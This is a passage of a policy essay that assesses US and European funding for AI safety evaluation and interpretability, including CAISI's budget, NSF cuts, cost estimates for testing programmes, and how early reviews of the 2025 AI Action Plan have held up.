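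Without labels, funders can also easily announce the same money twice. In 2018 the Commission planned to spend at least €1 billion a year on AI from its research and digital programmes. Open Future notes that the Commission later presented the same amount, from mainly the same programmes, as a new milestone in its Apply AI Strategy. The much larger InvestAI initiative aims for €200 billion, combining a €150 billion pledge from investors and companies with a €50 billion public top-up. EDRi reports that the €50 billion facility had raised no private capital by July 2026.

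The Commission's own account is more positive. *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, lists 19 "AI factories" (supercomputing centres with services for AI developers) and 13 regional access points. Physical facilities are better evidence than guidelines, but they provide little information about evaluation or interpretability, which need a lot of skilled people and a small part of that computing.

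### How much is enough?

Analysts who call a budget too small commonly compare it with what another country spends, a share of research spending, or the cost of the task. They often don't say why that is the right comparison.

Analysts comparing countries usually point out that Britain gives UK AISI nearly nine times as much as Congress gives CAISI. The gap is embarrassing for the United States, but it doesn't show that either sum is right. It is also unclear what parity would mean. Matching Britain's spending would take about $88 million a year, while matching it as a share of GDP would take around $700 million, because the American economy is roughly eight times as large. The smaller figure is more sensible, since testing a model costs the same whatever the size of a country's economy. But CAISI arguably has more to test, because most of the leading developers are American.

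Comparisons with China tend to concern open models. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter grew from 1.2% at the end of 2024 to 30% over 2025. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so its traffic is a poor guide to AI use worldwide. Governments also can't determine how much to spend from market share, because a subsidy may be neither necessary nor sufficient for American companies to regain the lead.

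Parity is also not always a reasonable aim. The Stack reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said her country shouldn't try to surpass the United States or China on data centres. Britain chose instead to be unusually strong in testing, which it could do for less than the price of one large data centre.

The best-known proposal for how much to spend on AI safety comes from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, they called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They listed interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous capabilities among the neglected problems. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

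The Atlantic Council puts American federal spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion a year, with little growth in four years. A third of that is $1.1 billion. AI Forge's $40 million and CAISI's $10 million come to 1.5% of the total, even if DARPA and NSF spend the whole $40 million in one year. That understates the share, because NSF and the military also fund relevant research through ordinary grants. Nobody publishes the full figure, so the gap between current spending and a third is unknown.

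Setting safety funding as a share of AI spending has the advantage that it grows with that spending, but the total includes work with few safety problems. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for using AI in science. Under the one-third rule, a pledge like that would require another $1.7 billion of safety research, although buying more software to sort telescope images, for example, doesn't make that software dangerous. Officials could also meet the target by relabelling existing grants, and outsiders would struggle to catch them without a system like the one the European auditors wanted. Bengio and colleagues' figure is best read as a defensible claim that safety deserves effort comparable to capabilities, rather than as an estimate of what the research would cost.

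Estimating the cost of the work is harder but more useful. Suppose Congress wants CAISI to test 20 models a year in three subjects, such as cyberattacks, biology and agent hijacking. Each test has 200 tasks, the model attempts each task ten times, and each attempt costs $100 in computing. The 60 tests would cost $12 million. If CAISI also needs 100 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, the total is $37 million, which is more than the $28 million the White House requested for 2027.

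The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If longer tasks raised the cost of an attempt to $500, the same programme would need $85 million. This supports Congressman Jay Obernolte's remark that nobody could yet know the right budget for CAISI. But a range of $37 million to $85 million is still useful, because the present $10 million is well below it. An agency that writes its own estimate has a reason to choose assumptions that raise it, so Congress should ask an outside body to check them.

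Campaigners sometimes prefer a more dramatic ratio, which compares technology companies' capital spending with CAISI's funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to the sum of figures that Fortune reported in October. That is up to about $74,000 for every dollar that Congress gives CAISI.

The ratio shows how small CAISI is beside the industry it examines, but it compares unlike things. The companies are buying buildings and chips that will last for years and also run ordinary cloud services, while CAISI mainly pays salaries and computing bills. A model needs the same tests whether it runs in one data centre or fifty. If the companies halved their construction, the ratio would look twice as good without making anyone safer. A much better comparison would be with the companies' spending on testing their own models, but they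 don't publish it.

### Promising research while cutting the science budget

The most serious complaint about the adequacy of US funding concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2025 the White House told agencies that AI and quantum computing were its top research priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Axios, *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, 2025). It then requested $4.0 billion for NSF for that fiscal year, although the agency had received about $8.8 billion in each of the two previous years. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, who put the proposed cut at 55%.

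NSF would not be the only loser. The request would also cut NASA by 23%, the Energy Department's Office of Science by 15% and the National Institutes of Health by 12%, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*

One reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that NSF can protect AI while shrinking everything else. The year before, it requested $655 million for AI out of a total of $3.9 billion, so AI would have received about a sixth of a much smaller budget. Ramzanali answers that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Interpretability researchers, for example, borrow freely from neuroscience and statistics.

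The other reply is that the administration is spending more on AI elsewhere. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress about the pledge at the same hearing where he said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. So at least part of the pledge seems to redirect money within a smaller total. The money is also for using AI in other sciences, so a researcher who studies why language models fail could lose an NSF grant and find nothing in the new programme to replace it.

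Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, rejecting a White House request to cut its budget to $3.9 billion. Appropriations are therefore a better guide to American policy than budget requests. But requests still do some damage, because a professor who expects a cut may be unwilling to commit to a student for five years.

Liu found some signs of this. Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, said a lack of funding had led his computer science department to limit itself to three graduate research scholars. But Trump's cuts can't have caused the limit, because it began in 2024, before he returned to office.

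Even after Congress appropriates money, researchers may not receive it. In July, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and gaps between planned and actual spending. He said he didn't know the details and that NSF had to be more deliberate about what it funded.

The White House budget office has also proposed letting political appointees decide which research proposals get funded. Kovac reports that thousands of scientists have criticized the idea. Kratsios replied that too few applicants were proposing groundbreaking work and that awards would still be based on merit. The change would be especially risky for research that tests whether AI works as promised, because an appointee might prefer to fund projects that make American AI look good.

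### Did any of it make a difference?

A government evaluation makes a difference if it changes a release, a purchase or a rule. The evidence is strongest for releases, where companies have changed products after a government reported problems. OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have credited UK AISI with finding several more in newer models.

Government testing's influence on larger decisions is harder to establish. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's best models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026. But the Wilson Center reports that the government acted after Anthropic's partners warned of ways to get around the models' safeguards. Officials might have done the same if CAISI had never existed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights after the British and American tests without any visible change of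 plan.

There is almost no record of how these commitments have affected AI purchases. The Wilson Center considers the government's new arrangements for making it easier for agencies to buy AI one of the plan's clearest achievements. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including the General Services Administration, which runs the new arrangements. If an agency had chosen a safer model because of a CAISI report, there might be no record of it.

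This could be fixed with fairly little effort. For releases, a developer could give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about before the government starts testing. If CAISI then finds five flaws and three are on the list, its contribution is the other two. The list would also give the developer some protection, because the developer could prove it had found those three itself.

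For purchases, the General Services Administration could send a one-page summary of CAISI's security findings to a random half of the government's buying offices and compare what the two halves buy over the next six months. If the summaries change nothing, CAISI should either write them differently or work on something else. Rules are the easiest to check, because American agencies normally have to explain the evidence behind a new regulation, and anyone can search those explanations for government test results.

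No agency has announced an exercise like this. The Atlantic Council suggests that research agencies should have resident units to study which funding methods work, and such a unit would be well suited to run one. For now, analysts who say that government evaluation matters are relying on a few cases in which flaws were fixed and on a plausible argument, while those who say it achieves nothing have no better evidence.

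### How the first reactions have aged

The first reviews of the AI Action Plan, in July 2025, were mostly favourable. CSET, which studies technology and security, gave as one reason that the White House had adopted many ideas from the more than 10,000 public comments it received. Some reviewers had contributed ideas to the plan themselves. The Federation of American Scientists, which generally favours more public spending on science, praised the sections on interpretability and procurement and noted that they resembled its own proposals. Its praise may still be right, but it is weaker evidence of the plan's quality than praise from a group whose advice the White House had ignored.

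Warnings about implementation have proved more accurate than the praise. The Federation said the plan would remain aspirational without money, staff and timelines. Sixteen months later, the interpretability programme has announced no awards, and CAISI is still waiting for a larger budget. CSET observed that the White House could use only the tools of the executive branch, and the parts of the plan that need Congress have moved slowest. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a non-profit interested in the legal side of advanced AI, wrote that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out, and that evaluation needed personnel, expertise and legal authority. CAISI has the expertise, but it has too few people and lacks the legal authority to make developers cooperate.

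Supporters of stronger safeguards read more into the plan than it contained. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a call for major investment in interpretability as central to the plan and compared the plan's evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug approvals. The plan specified no amount for interpretability. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, while CAISI relies on volunteers. The FDA also has about $7 billion a year, nearly half from company fees, which is more than 500 times CAISI's budget. The group, which lobbies for AI safeguards, may have wanted to encourage an administration it had expected to be worse.

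It was more perceptive about politics, warning that vague rules against "ideological bias" could politicize what the government buys. The most visible political interference came in testing, where the White House removed CAISI's director and temporarily stopped CAISI from publishing. The group did not predict that, and neither did CSET, the Federation or Bullock, perhaps because the plan gave CAISI so much to do.

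The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and light regulation, welcomed the plan's support for open models and its respect for developers' right to choose. The government's support for open models has lasted, at least in their exemption from the voluntary reviews. R Street also expected the new national AI research plan to be central to the next phase, because it would turn the priorities into research programmes. R Street was right that the document matters, but the White House has still not published it.

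The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, worried that the plan had too few concrete recommendations, and it was right. It also worried that the plan's industrial policy would waste public money. That may yet prove true of chip factories and data centres, but evaluation and interpretability have received too little money for waste to be the main problem.

CSET noted that the White House said nothing about immigration, although many commenters, including Google, had stressed that America needs foreign talent to stay ahead. The omission matters more now because DARPA's restrictions on foreign researchers in AI Forge have made that talent harder to use.
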